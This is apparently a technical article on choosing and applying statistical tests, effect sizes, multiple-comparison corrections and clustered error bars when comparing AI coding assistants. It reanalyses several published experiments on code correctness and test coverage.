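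Even when coverage and bug detection are strongly correlated, a small lead in coverage is weak evidence of better bug detection. Zhao and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.761 between branch coverage and bug detection across their settings, which means that in roughly 88% of all pairs of settings, the one with higher coverage also found more bugs. The other 12% or so are probably mostly pairs with similar coverage. As coverage approaches 100% for every assistant, more pairs will be that close, and mutation score will become the more useful measure because it can still differ between them.

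In the twelve-algorithm experiment, ChatGPT's small lead in coverage is no reason to expect that its tests would have caught more bugs. The reference implementations were correct, so a test that failed on them was wrong and couldn't reveal a new bug until somebody corrected the test. Copilot had more suites without such tests. The experimenters could have compared the two assistants' fault detection by running the correct suites on mutants of the twelve implementations, which are short enough to make mutation testing practical.

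## Choosing a statistical test for the comparison

The right significance test depends on whether the score is pass/fail or a number such as coverage, and on whether the assistants worked on the same tasks. The wrong test can hide a real difference, and even with the right one, a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter to a developer.

### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

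The t-test, the best-known test for comparing two averages, assumes in its textbook form that scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Scores for code rarely do. A program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Coverage must fall between 0% and 100%, and many test suites score close to 100%.

Beer and colleagues tested each of their datasets for normality, found that none was normal, and therefore used nonparametric tests. This is the usual procedure in software engineering. It owes much to Arcuri and Briand's *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, written for researchers whose programs make random choices and so give a different result on every run, a description that fits language models well. Arcuri and Briand reviewed papers from 2009 and found that most did not properly account for this randomness. A later review, *A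 Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, found the same in papers from 2009 and 2010. Ortin summarizes Arcuri and Briand's guidelines as using nonparametric tests, reporting effect sizes and repeating each run a minimum number of times.

Non-normal scores are a weaker reason to avoid the t-test than many papers suggest. The test mainly requires the average to be approximately normally distributed, and the average of several hundred scores usually is, even if each score is 0 or 1. In the twelve-algorithm experiment, 536 of ChatGPT's 600 Java programs were correct, compared with 453 of Copilot's 600. This difference is 6.4 standard errors (the typical size of a chance deviation) by a t-test and 6.3 by the nonparametric test that Beer and colleagues used. The choice of test matters more when there are few samples or when a handful of extreme values dominate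 the average.

### How a rank test works

The Mann–Whitney test, the most common in these experiments, replaces scores with ranks. Suppose three test suites from assistant A cover 60%, 85% and 100% of the code, and three from assistant B cover 55%, 70% and 85%. The six scores in order are 55, 60, 70, 85, 85 and 100. The two scores of 85 share ranks 4 and 5, so each gets 4.5. A's ranks add up to 2 + 4.5 + 6 = 12.5 and B's to 8.5.

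Counting pairs gives the same information. Comparing each of A's three suites with each of B's gives nine pairs. A scores higher in six and ties in one, and a tie counts as half a point, so A gets 6.5 points and B gets 2.5. These are the two possible values of U, and most software reports the smaller. If the assistants were equally good, each would get about 4.5. The test calculates how often a random division of the six scores into two groups of three would be at least as lopsided as the real one.

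With only three scores per assistant, a two-sided rank test cannot reach significance at the 5% level. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, so even if all of assistant A's scores were higher than all of B's, p would be 2/20, or 10%.

Because only the order of the scores matters, an extreme score has limited influence. If A's best suite scored 1,000 instead of 100, U would not change.

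### What the test does and does not compare

A test calculates p under an assumption called the null hypothesis. For the Mann–Whitney test, the null hypothesis is that both groups of scores come from the same distribution. The test can produce a low p even when the two groups have the same median, although researchers often describe it as a comparison of medians, and Beer and colleagues write that it uses mean ranks or medians. For example, more than half of the Java programs from both ChatGPT and Copilot were correct, so the median program is correct for each assistant, yet p is below 0.001.

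The test compares ranks rather than averages. ChatGPT's lead in average coverage was 1.6 points in Java (p = 0.008) and 3.9 points in Python (p = 0.391). The published U values help explain why only the smaller lead was significant. One assistant's suites won 11% more of the pairs than they lost in Java, but only 3% more in Python. A few suites with very low coverage can lower an average by several points while hardly affecting the ranks, and something like this probably happened in Python.

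The Mann–Whitney test is sensitive to whether one assistant's scores tend to be higher than the other's, so it can miss other kinds of differences. Suppose one assistant's test suites always cover 50% of the code, while the other's cover 0% half of the time and 100% the other half. The distributions are very different, but each assistant scores higher in half of the pairs, so any significant result would be due to chance.

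### Matching the test to the design

| Design | Numerical scores | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent groups | Mann–Whitney | Mann–Whitney or two-proportion test |
| Two assistants on the same tasks | Wilcoxon signed-rank or sign test | McNemar |
| Three or more independent groups | Kruskal–Wallis, then Dunn's test for pairs | Kruskal–Wallis or chi-square test |
| Three or more assistants on the same tasks | Friedman | Cochran's Q, then McNemar for pairs |

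The Kruskal–Wallis test extends the Mann–Whitney test to several groups. A significant result indicates that at least one group differs from another but doesn't identify which, so researchers follow it with Dunn's test, which compares pairs of groups using the ranks from the full set of scores. *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams* (2025) compares several language models this way. The Friedman test applies when all the assistants attempted the same tasks. It ranks the assistants within each task, so a hard task that lowers every assistant's score doesn't affect the comparison.

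When two assistants attempt the same tasks, the sign test counts how many tasks each one wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each win. It ranks the score differences by size, then compares the ranks of the tasks one assistant won with those of the tasks the other won. This test is more sensitive, but it works best when the differences are distributed fairly symmetrically.

Beer and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test and the sign test to check whether the assistants had changed between spring and autumn 2023. They averaged the 50 samples for each of the six shared algorithms, which gave six pairs. Style violations in Copilot's code fell by about one per program, a drop that was significant by the Wilcoxon test but not by the sign test.

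With six pairs and exact two-sided p-values, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test cannot disagree about significance at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon p-value falls below 5% only if all six changes go in the same direction, and in that case both tests give p = 2/64, or 3.1%. A disagreement must therefore come from a one-sided test or from an approximate formula, which is unreliable for so few pairs.

When testing whether ChatGPT's correctness had improved, Beer and colleagues excluded the one algorithm on which it had risen by about 70 points because they considered it an outlier. With the five remaining pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value possible in either the sign test or the Wilcoxon test is 2/32, or 6.3%, so neither could have shown a significant improvement at the 5% level even if all five pairs had improved. The exclusion was also unnecessary, because the sign test counts an improvement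 of any size as one win and the Wilcoxon test only gives the largest one the top rank.

Some studies use a paired test for some measures and an unpaired test for others. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tests whether describing the user in the prompt changes the code. It uses McNemar's test to compare correctness task by task, but for numerical scores such as complexity it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ignores which scores come from the same task. If some tasks need much more complex code than others, that variation makes a real effect of the description harder to detect.

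### McNemar's test on 116 tasks

Xiang and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex review each other's drafts, and recorded one pass or fail for each of 116 tasks under every condition. McNemar's test suits this design because it counts only the discordant tasks, which pass under one condition and fail under the other.

Claude Code alone solved 106 tasks, and the total fell to 96 after Codex reviewed the drafts. The review fixed 3 drafts and broke 13, so 16 tasks were discordant. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the probability of three or fewer fixes among the 16 discordant tasks would be 697/65,536, or 1.06%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.021.

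The last column of the table shows what the Mann–Whitney test would give if the experimenters ignored the pairing and compared only the totals:

| Comparison | Only the first correct | Only the second correct | McNemar p | Unpaired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex reviewed by Claude Code / Codex alone | 26 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Codex reviewed by Codex / Codex alone | 21 | 6 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
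| Claude Code reviewed by Codex / Claude Code alone | 3 | 13 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| Claude Code reviewed by Codex / Codex reviewed by Claude Code | 5 | 13 | 0.096 | 0.13 |

McNemar's test, which is paired, gives a smaller p-value than the unpaired test in every row, and in the third row only the paired result is significant. The p-values are smaller because of the tasks on which both conditions agree. McNemar's test removes the variation in task difficulty that an unpaired test treats as noise.

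Xiang and colleagues' table of tests leaves out Claude Code alone against Codex alone, the comparison many readers will want most. The totals, 106 successes for Claude Code and 83 for Codex, are enough to show that the difference is significant. Claude Code failed only 10 tasks, so Codex succeeded on at most 10 tasks that Claude Code failed. The number of tasks on which only Claude Code succeeded must be 23 higher than the number on which only Codex did, because the totals differ by 23. In the case least favourable to Claude Code, the discordant counts are therefore 33 and 10, which gives p = 0.0006.

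A common shortcut replaces the coin tosses with a formula. If *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses McNemar's test on 164 tasks. It also reports the odds ratio *b*/*c*, which measures how one-sided the disagreements are, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of discordant tasks (those that only one of the two conditions passes) in each direction. For counts of 13 and 3, χ² is 6.25 and the odds ratio is 4.3. The χ² approximation gives p = 0.012, while the exact binomial test gives p = 0.021, so the exact test is safer when there are few discordant tasks.

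Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *CodeAssay* to compare seven models on 185 Python tasks. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions, first showed that the models did not all perform equally well (Q = 121.7, p < 0.001). Exact McNemar tests then found significant differences between 12 of the 21 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 5 solved every task that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved, plus 14 that Gemini missed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 98.9% of the tasks, and each solved two that the other missed.

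With pass or fail data, every difference is 0, 1 or −1, so all the discordant tasks share the same rank, and the usual approximate form of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test reduces to McNemar's shortcut formula. It would therefore be more exact to call signed-rank tests redundant for such data than to call them inappropriate, as Siddeeq and colleagues do.

### Rank tests on pass or fail data

The Mann–Whitney test compares each of ChatGPT's 600 Java programs with each of Copilot's 600, for a total of 360,000 pairs. Only ChatGPT's program is correct in 536 × 147 = 78,792 pairs, and only Copilot's is correct in 64 × 453 = 28,992. The other 252,216 pairs are ties. Adding half of the ties to Copilot's 28,992 gives U = 155,100, the value that Beer and colleagues report.

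There is a shorter way. If *d* is the difference between the two proportions of correct samples, then

U = n₁n₂(1 − d) / 2

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of samples. With *d* = 0.1383, the formula again gives 360,000 × 0.8617 / 2 = 155,100. It also reproduces the published values for test suites, 56,880 in Java and 57,960 in Python.

U therefore adds no information beyond the two percentages. Neither does the z-score, which is the number of standard errors between the result and what equal assistants would produce. For the Java programs, the Mann–Whitney test gives z = 6.291 after the standard correction for ties, and the two-proportion test taught in introductory courses gives 6.294. The values differ slightly because one formula divides by the total number of samples, *N*, and the other by *N* − 1.

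The Kruskal–Wallis test is the chi-square test in disguise. ChatGPT wrote 50, 44 and 41 correct Java test suites out of 120 with the three prompting approaches. If the approaches were equally good, we would expect 45 correct and 75 incorrect suites from each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared deviations, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = (5² + 1² + 4²)/45 + (5² + 1² + 4²)/75 = 1.493

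Multiplying by (N − 1)/N = 359/360 gives 1.489, exactly the H that Beer and colleagues report, with p = 0.475.

So the rank tests on correctness in this experiment are sound comparisons of percentages, but being "nonparametric" gives them no extra protection. Readers can check such results with a pocket calculator if the paper reports the counts.

### Effect sizes, and a gap called negligible

With enough samples, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so many papers also report an effect size. Three measures often accompany rank tests:

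- **Cliff's delta** is the share of pairs that one assistant wins minus the share that the other wins. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that wins and losses balance.
- **Vargha–Delaney A** is the share of pairs that one assistant wins plus half of the ties. It runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the neutral value.
- **r** is the z-score divided by the square root of the total number of samples.

For the Java programs, delta is (78,792 − 28,992)/360,000 = 0.138. On pass or fail data, delta always equals the difference between the two proportions, here 13.8 percentage points. Researchers usually translate effect sizes into words with fixed cut-offs:

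| Measure | Java programs | Cut-offs for small, medium and large | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.182 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Small |
| Vargha–Delaney A | 0.569 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.71 | Small |
| Cliff's delta | 0.138 | 0.147, 0.33, 0.474 | Negligible |

Vargha and Delaney's A and Cliff's delta carry the same information, since delta is 2A − 1. An A of 0.56 corresponds to a delta of 0.12. This gap counts as small on the A scale and negligible on the delta scale only because the two scales use different cut-offs.

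*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) credits Romano and colleagues with the cut-offs for delta. The cut-offs match figures that the psychologist Jacob Cohen tabulated for normal curves, which have little to do with programs that pass or fail. For example, if the centres of two normal curves are 0.2 standard deviations apart, 14.7% of their combined area does not overlap.

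The cut-offs lead to odd conclusions when applied to pass rates. ChatGPT was right 89.3% of the time in Java, so a perfect assistant would lead it by only 10.7 points, which counts as negligible. ChatGPT's lead over Copilot in Java also counts as negligible, although Copilot produced 2.3 times as many faulty programs (147 to 64), a difference that would matter to a developer who has to find and fix them. In Python, ChatGPT's lead was 16.7 points, only three more than in Java, but it counts as small rather than negligible.

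Delta also depends on what the experimenter treats as one observation. Ortin compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a small Qwen model on HumanEval, treating each complete run through the benchmark's 164 tasks as one observation, with 30 runs for Gemini and 67 for Qwen. Gemini averaged 93.4% and Qwen 82.4%. Every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen run, so delta was 1.0, the largest possible value. If Ortin had compared individual programs instead, delta would have been 0.11, which is negligible. Averaging over 164 tasks removes most of the variation, and the same difference in averages produces a larger delta when there is less variation.

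The cut-offs for delta help identify differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter. ChatGPT's Python programs averaged 2.4 style violations and Copilot's averaged 2.0 (p = 0.007). Delta is 0.09, which is labelled negligible, and few developers would choose an assistant for 0.4 fewer style violations per program. But a nine-point gap in the percentage of working programs would also be labelled negligible. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-OSS passed 9 percentage points more of the tests on newer classes than on older ones. The difference was significant, with a delta of 0.125 in magnitude, and they describe it as negligible in practice. However, the models passed at most about a third of the tests on such classes, so nine points is a substantial part of what they achieved.

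Ortin calls the cut-offs general guidelines, not universal definitions of practical importance. For pass rates, it is simpler to leave out the labels and report the difference in percentage points, with both failure rates.

### Many tests at once

At the 5% threshold, a test comparing two equally good assistants gives a significant result about once in 20 attempts. Beer and colleagues list 29 tests in the appendix of their twelve-algorithm experiment and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%.

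The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to limit false positives across several tests, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not below 0.05. That result and all later ones count as not significant.

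Beer and colleagues ran four Kruskal–Wallis tests to see whether the prompting approach affected coverage, one for each combination of assistant and language:

| Effect of prompting on coverage | Original p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Python | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Copilot, Python | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Copilot, Java | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.068 | 0.045 |
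| ChatGPT, Java | 0.407 | 1 | 0.407 | 0.407 |

The p-value for Copilot in Java is the third smallest, so Holm's correction doubles it from 0.034 to 0.068, and the result is no longer significant. Both Python results remain significant under any correction.

The last column shows the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is more lenient than Holm's method. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by the p-value's rank, here 0.034 × 4/3. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, whereas Holm's method limits the chance of having any false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an exploratory study in which researchers will check interesting results later, but Holm's method is better for a claim that someone will act on.

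The choice of correction also affects Xiang and colleagues' results. They compared six conditions, which make 15 pairs, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This raised the p-value for the damage Codex did when reviewing Claude Code's drafts from 0.021 to 0.046, just below the significance threshold. Holm's correction would raise it to 0.19. Codex's improvement from reviewing its own drafts would also no longer be significant (p = 0.07), but its improvement after review by Claude Code would be.

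How many tests to group into one family is partly a matter of judgement. If all 29 tests in the appendix count as one family, Holm's correction leaves the p-value for ChatGPT's lead in correct programs far below 0.001, and Copilot's lead in correct test suites remains significant in Java (p = 0.015) and Python (p = 0.042). The p-values for ChatGPT's lead in Java coverage and Copilot's lead in Python code style rise to about 0.1. The main result, that ChatGPT is better at programs and Copilot at tests, therefore does not depend on how the tests are grouped, but the smaller findings do.

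Recent studies correct for multiple comparisons more often. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* applies all three corrections to its 18 comparisons. *Think Before You Code* (2026) counts a difference as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 after Holm's correction and its confidence interval excludes zero. Of its 288 comparisons, 258 were significant. Many of the other 30 concerned pass@1, which was often so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference.

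### Intervals, permutation tests and regression models

Some researchers would replace rank tests or give them a smaller role, partly because U and p don't show how large a difference might be. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes. For the Java programs, ChatGPT's lead is 13.8 points, with an interval from 9.6 to 18.1 if we treat all 600 programs from each assistant as independent. That interval makes a lead as small as 5 points or as large as 25 unlikely. Ortin therefore asks researchers to report the difference and its interval along with the test and the effect size.

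A confidence interval is most informative when a test finds no significant difference. A p-value of 1 for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the two are equally good or that the experiment was too small to tell. Out of 185 tasks, each model succeeded on two that the other failed, which gives an interval of roughly −2 to +2 percentage points, so any real gap on tasks like these is probably small. Reporting an interval also discourages reading too much into a small p-value. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says of its McNemar's test results that p < 0.05 "proves" that the differences between models reflect true variations in ability. A small p-value only means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

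Permutation tests use the same logic as rank tests but keep the original scores. The experimenter shuffles the labels that show which assistant produced which result, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling within each task preserves the pairing. The experimenter can choose any measure, including the difference in average coverage, which the Mann–Whitney test does not assess. When each assistant has one pass or fail result per task, shuffling within tasks gives the same answer as the exact McNemar test.

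*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 models by how fast their correct code ran and how much memory and energy it used. The researchers compared two programs only if both solved the same problem in the same language, and combined the wins and losses into a strength score for each model. To test whether the models differed at all, they shuffled the models' names within each problem and language. They tested the 78 pairs of models with the bootstrap, using Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The bootstrap repeatedly draws problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ranking each time. They drew whole problems because results for the same problem in different languages are related. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model beat significantly on any of the three measures. One of the two problem sets had only 10 problems,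 and the researchers warn that the pairwise tests had little power there.

Regression models can estimate several influences at once. Beer and colleagues tested the assistants and the languages separately, so none of the Mann–Whitney tests in their paper shows whether switching to Python lowers Copilot's correctness more than ChatGPT's. Copilot's share of correct programs fell by 13.0 points and ChatGPT's by 10.2, a difference of 2.8 points. A simple regression with a term for the combination of assistant and language gives an interval for this difference from about 4 points in Copilot's favour to 9 in ChatGPT's (p = 0.40), so there is no good evidence that the switch affects Copilot more.

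Rahman and colleagues compared synthetic and real classes using a regression that adjusted for branch coverage. The adjustment reduced the estimated gap only from 0.94 to 0.90 on the model's scale. A rank test could have detected the gap but not shown that it remained after the adjustment.

Defenders of rank tests can reply that each of these alternatives requires more decisions. A regression requires a formula for how the influences combine, and a formula that suits coverage of 50% may fail near 100%. Researchers can also try several models and report the one whose result they prefer, which is harder to do with a Mann–Whitney test. The bootstrap is unreliable with very few tasks. Ranks may also describe typical running times better than an average does, because one slow program can take a thousand times as long as the rest. When the difference is large, all the methods tend to agree, as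 the t-test and the rank test did on the Java programs.

For correctness, a rank test on pass or fail data already compares percentages, so adding an interval for the difference requires no extra assumptions. Experimenters with one sample per task can report the discordant counts, the exact McNemar p-value, and the difference in percentage points with its interval. For coverage, they can use a permutation test within tasks, because most readers want to know how far apart the averages are. Neither method corrects the error of counting 50 attempts at one algorithm as 50 separate tasks.

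## Repeated samples and the real sample size

Each assistant wrote 50 Java programs for each of twelve algorithms, but the Mann–Whitney test compared the 600 samples from ChatGPT with the 600 from Copilot as if each came from a different task. If Copilot's first 20 merge sort programs are all correct, the next 30 probably will be too, so they add little to what we know about Copilot, and less than a thirteenth algorithm would. Similarly, pollsters who questioned twelve people 50 times each would have 600 answers from only twelve people.

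### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Scores in such an experiment vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and an assistant may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w)

Here σ_b² is the variance of success rates between tasks. The other term, μ_w, measures the variation between attempts at the same task. It is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the success rate on one task.

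Suppose an assistant solves three tasks 100%, 90% and 20% of the time. Then σ_b² is 0.127 and μ_w is 0.083, so ρ is 0.60. If it solved each task 70% of the time, ρ would be 0. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, ρ would be 1.

With *m* samples per task, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is how many times larger the variance of the average is than it would be with independent samples. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table shows the result for twelve tasks with ρ = 0.59:

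| Samples per task | Total samples | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 60 | 3.4 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 120 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 600 | 29.9 | 20.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 20.3 |

Going from one sample per task to five adds about six to the effective sample size. The next 45 add only two.

### How large ρ is for code

The value 0.59 comes from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 99 recent LeetCode problems to 16 models in March and April 2026, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, and submitted the 15,840 answers to LeetCode's judge. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems.

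These values limit what repetition can achieve. Unlimited runs would reduce the variance of a score by a factor of 1 + μ_w/σ_b², or 1/ρ, compared with a single run. Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling, and its median across models was 1.34. Because the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most.

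With correctly calculated intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. But the study used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature should make repeated attempts differ more, which would lower the correlation between them (ρ).

Ortin's HumanEval experiment, run at a temperature of 2.0, allows a rough check. When the tasks stay the same, a model's score changes from run to run only because its attempts vary, so we can estimate μ_w from the spread of the scores. Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which gives μ_w = 164 × 0.011² ≈ 0.020. At an average success rate of 93.35%, the total variance is 0.9335 × 0.0665 ≈ 0.062, so about two thirds of it comes from the tasks (ρ ≈ 0.68). The same calculation gives ρ ≈ 0.53 for the small Qwen model, so differences between tasks accounted for more than half of the variance in both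 models, even at this high temperature.

### The twelve algorithms recalculated

With ρ = 0.59, the 600 Java programs from each assistant carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The z-score for ChatGPT's lead falls from 6.29 to 6.29/√29.9 = 1.15, which corresponds to p = 0.25. For Python, the z-score falls from 6.35 to 1.16. In both languages, any ρ above about 0.19 would make the lead nonsignificant.

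Copilot's lead in test suites is more fragile because its z-scores were lower. Each assistant wrote 30 suites per algorithm in each language, and a ρ of only 0.06 in Java or 0.05 in Python would make the lead statistically insignificant.

These calculations test whether ChatGPT would also lead on other algorithms of this kind. If the comparison is limited to these twelve algorithms, their difficulty is fixed and only the variation between attempts is due to chance, so z rises to 6.29/√(1 − 0.59) = 9.8. ChatGPT was therefore better on average on these twelve in autumn 2023.

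The usual confidence interval treats every sample as independent, which gives it the wrong width both for predicting results on new problems and for estimating results on the same problems. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems.

The z-score of 1.15 also needs a correction, because it treats the assistants as if each had received its own set of algorithms. Both had the same twelve, so the proper analysis is paired and subtracts one assistant's success rate from the other's on each algorithm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

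SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both assistants have the same standard error, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example says that it falls by a third, but the formula gives a half.) For the Java programs, a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more between the assistants' success rates would make ChatGPT's lead significant again.

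Beer and colleagues' paper gives only totals across the algorithms, and the results for each algorithm are in their online repository. The totals still limit what a paired analysis could find. ChatGPT led by 33 programs on the six algorithms from the spring experiment and by 50 on the six added ones. The table shows what a paired analysis would find if a few algorithms in each group contributed equally to the lead and the assistants tied on the rest.

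| Algorithms on which ChatGPT leads | p, paired t-test | p, exact test |
|---|---|---|
| One original, one added | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Two original, two added | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Three original, three added | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| All twelve | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The exact test is a permutation test that swaps the assistants' results on whole algorithms. It is safer here because the differences between the assistants include a few large leads and many ties, so they do not follow a bell curve.

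ChatGPT made only two mistakes on the original six algorithms, so Copilot can't have been far ahead on any of them. Copilot may have been ahead on some of the added algorithms, which would raise the p-values. ChatGPT's lead would therefore be good evidence about other algorithms if it extended to at least half of the twelve and Copilot wasn't far ahead on any of the others, but weak evidence if it came from only two or three.

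### A 12-point gain from one algorithm

The same problem affects the claim that ChatGPT improved during 2023. On the six Java algorithms that Hansson and Ellréus had used in spring, ChatGPT wrote 36 more correct programs in autumn, a gain of 12 percentage points. The gain was highly significant on a Mann–Whitney test (U = 39,600, p < 0.001), but that test treats all 300 programs in each round as independent.

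One of the six algorithms improved by about 70 points, or 35 programs, which alone raised the average by 11.7 points (70/6). The other five together gained about one program.

The improvement on that one algorithm is real, since ChatGPT went from about 15 correct programs out of 50 to nearly 50. But a single misunderstanding, such as what the method should return, could cause 35 failures, and correcting it would not necessarily make the model better at anything else. Treating the six algorithms as six observations gives an average gain of 12 points, with a standard error of about 12 and a 95% interval from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 42.

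Beer and colleagues recognised that their samples were not independent, so they also ran paired tests on the averages for each algorithm. But without the algorithm on which ChatGPT had improved so much, those tests had too few pairs to reach significance, and the remaining data showed almost no improvement. The paper says that only the test assuming independent samples supports the gain in correctness. The best reading is that ChatGPT improved greatly on one algorithm, and that the other five were already too easy to show any progress.

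The spring results also give a rough value of ρ for this kind of experiment. About 35 of ChatGPT's 38 failures came from one algorithm, which puts ρ between 0.6 and 0.7. Six algorithms are too few for a precise estimate, but 0.59 seems reasonable to assume.

### Error bars based on tasks

The simplest way to avoid false precision is to average the samples for each task and use those averages as the data. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, do much the same and also work when some tasks have more samples than others. The formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for samples from the same task:

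SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here *n* is the total number of samples, s̄ is the average score, and the sum includes every ordered pair of different samples from the same task. If two samples both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose an assistant attempts four tasks ten times each, always solving two of them and never solving the other two. Its average is 50%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 7.9 points, but the clustered standard error is 25 points, the same as if it had attempted each task once.

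The adjustment can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in each of ten languages. An experiment that gives an assistant the same tasks in Java, Python, C and JavaScript has the same structure, so its results in the four languages do not count as four separate sets of tasks.

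Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and at temperature 1 its success rates on individual questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variation between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps.

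Clustered errors need many tasks to be reliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to any method that assumes a normally distributed average when there are fewer than a few hundred tasks. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that assumption for large samples. They simulated results with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Clustered and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small samples.

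The usual formula for a confidence interval fails most obviously when an assistant solves every task. For 12 out of 12 tasks, it gives 100% plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent pass or fail results, runs from 76% to 100%.

For repeated samples, they recommend a Bayesian model that gives each task its own success rate. The software tries many combinations of overall success rate and variation between tasks, and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. In their simulations, only this method was accurate for clustered data at every sample size, but the simulated data came from the same distributions that the method assumes, which gave it an advantage. In simulations with other distributions, it generally did at least as well as the usual intervals, though it was not always accurate.

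A bootstrap that draws whole tasks is easier to explain and suits experiments with many tasks. For the twelve algorithms, it would repeatedly draw algorithms at random, keeping all 50 samples from both assistants for each one drawn, and the middle 95% of the resulting differences would form the interval. Drawing individual programs would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent. With only twelve algorithms, even drawing whole algorithms gives an interval about 15% narrower than the standard t interval, so the t interval or the exact test is a better choice.

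The same distinction applies to permutation tests. Shuffling individual programs within each algorithm tests whether the assistants differ on these twelve algorithms. To test whether the difference extends to other algorithms, an experimenter has to swap all 50 results for an algorithm together.

### Adaptive sampling

Ortin's *SafeLLM4SE* adds runs until the result is precise enough, instead of fixing the number in advance. The experimenter chooses a minimum number of runs, a maximum width for the confidence interval and a token budget. After the minimum, the software adds one run at a time, recalculates the interval and stops when it is narrow enough or the budget is used up.

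The HumanEval experiment required at least 30 complete runs and an interval no wider than one percentage point. Gemini met the width target after 30 runs. Qwen's scores varied nearly twice as much, so it needed 67. A fixed number of runs would have wasted some on Gemini or left Qwen's interval too wide.

The intervals are narrow, at 92.9% to 93.8% for Gemini and 81.9% to 82.9% for Qwen. As Ortin states, they apply to repeated runs on the same 164 tasks. To estimate performance on new tasks like those in HumanEval, the margins of error grow from about half a point to about 3 points for Gemini and 4 for Qwen. Gemini's 11-point lead remains significant with these wider margins, but a lead of one or two points would not.

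Adaptive sampling would be misleading with only a few tasks. Enough runs on the twelve algorithms would make the interval as narrow as the experimenter wanted, but no number of runs can show how the assistants would do on a thirteenth. An experimenter who wants to generalise should add tasks instead of runs and calculate the interval from the task averages. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough may also leave it slightly too narrow, because the experimenter is more likely to stop when the results happen to vary little.

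### Tasks that share a source

Even different tasks may not be independent. Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman–Ford and Floyd–Warshall all find shortest paths, so an assistant that misunderstands how one prompt represents a graph may fail on all three. The twelve algorithms may therefore provide less evidence than twelve independent tasks would.

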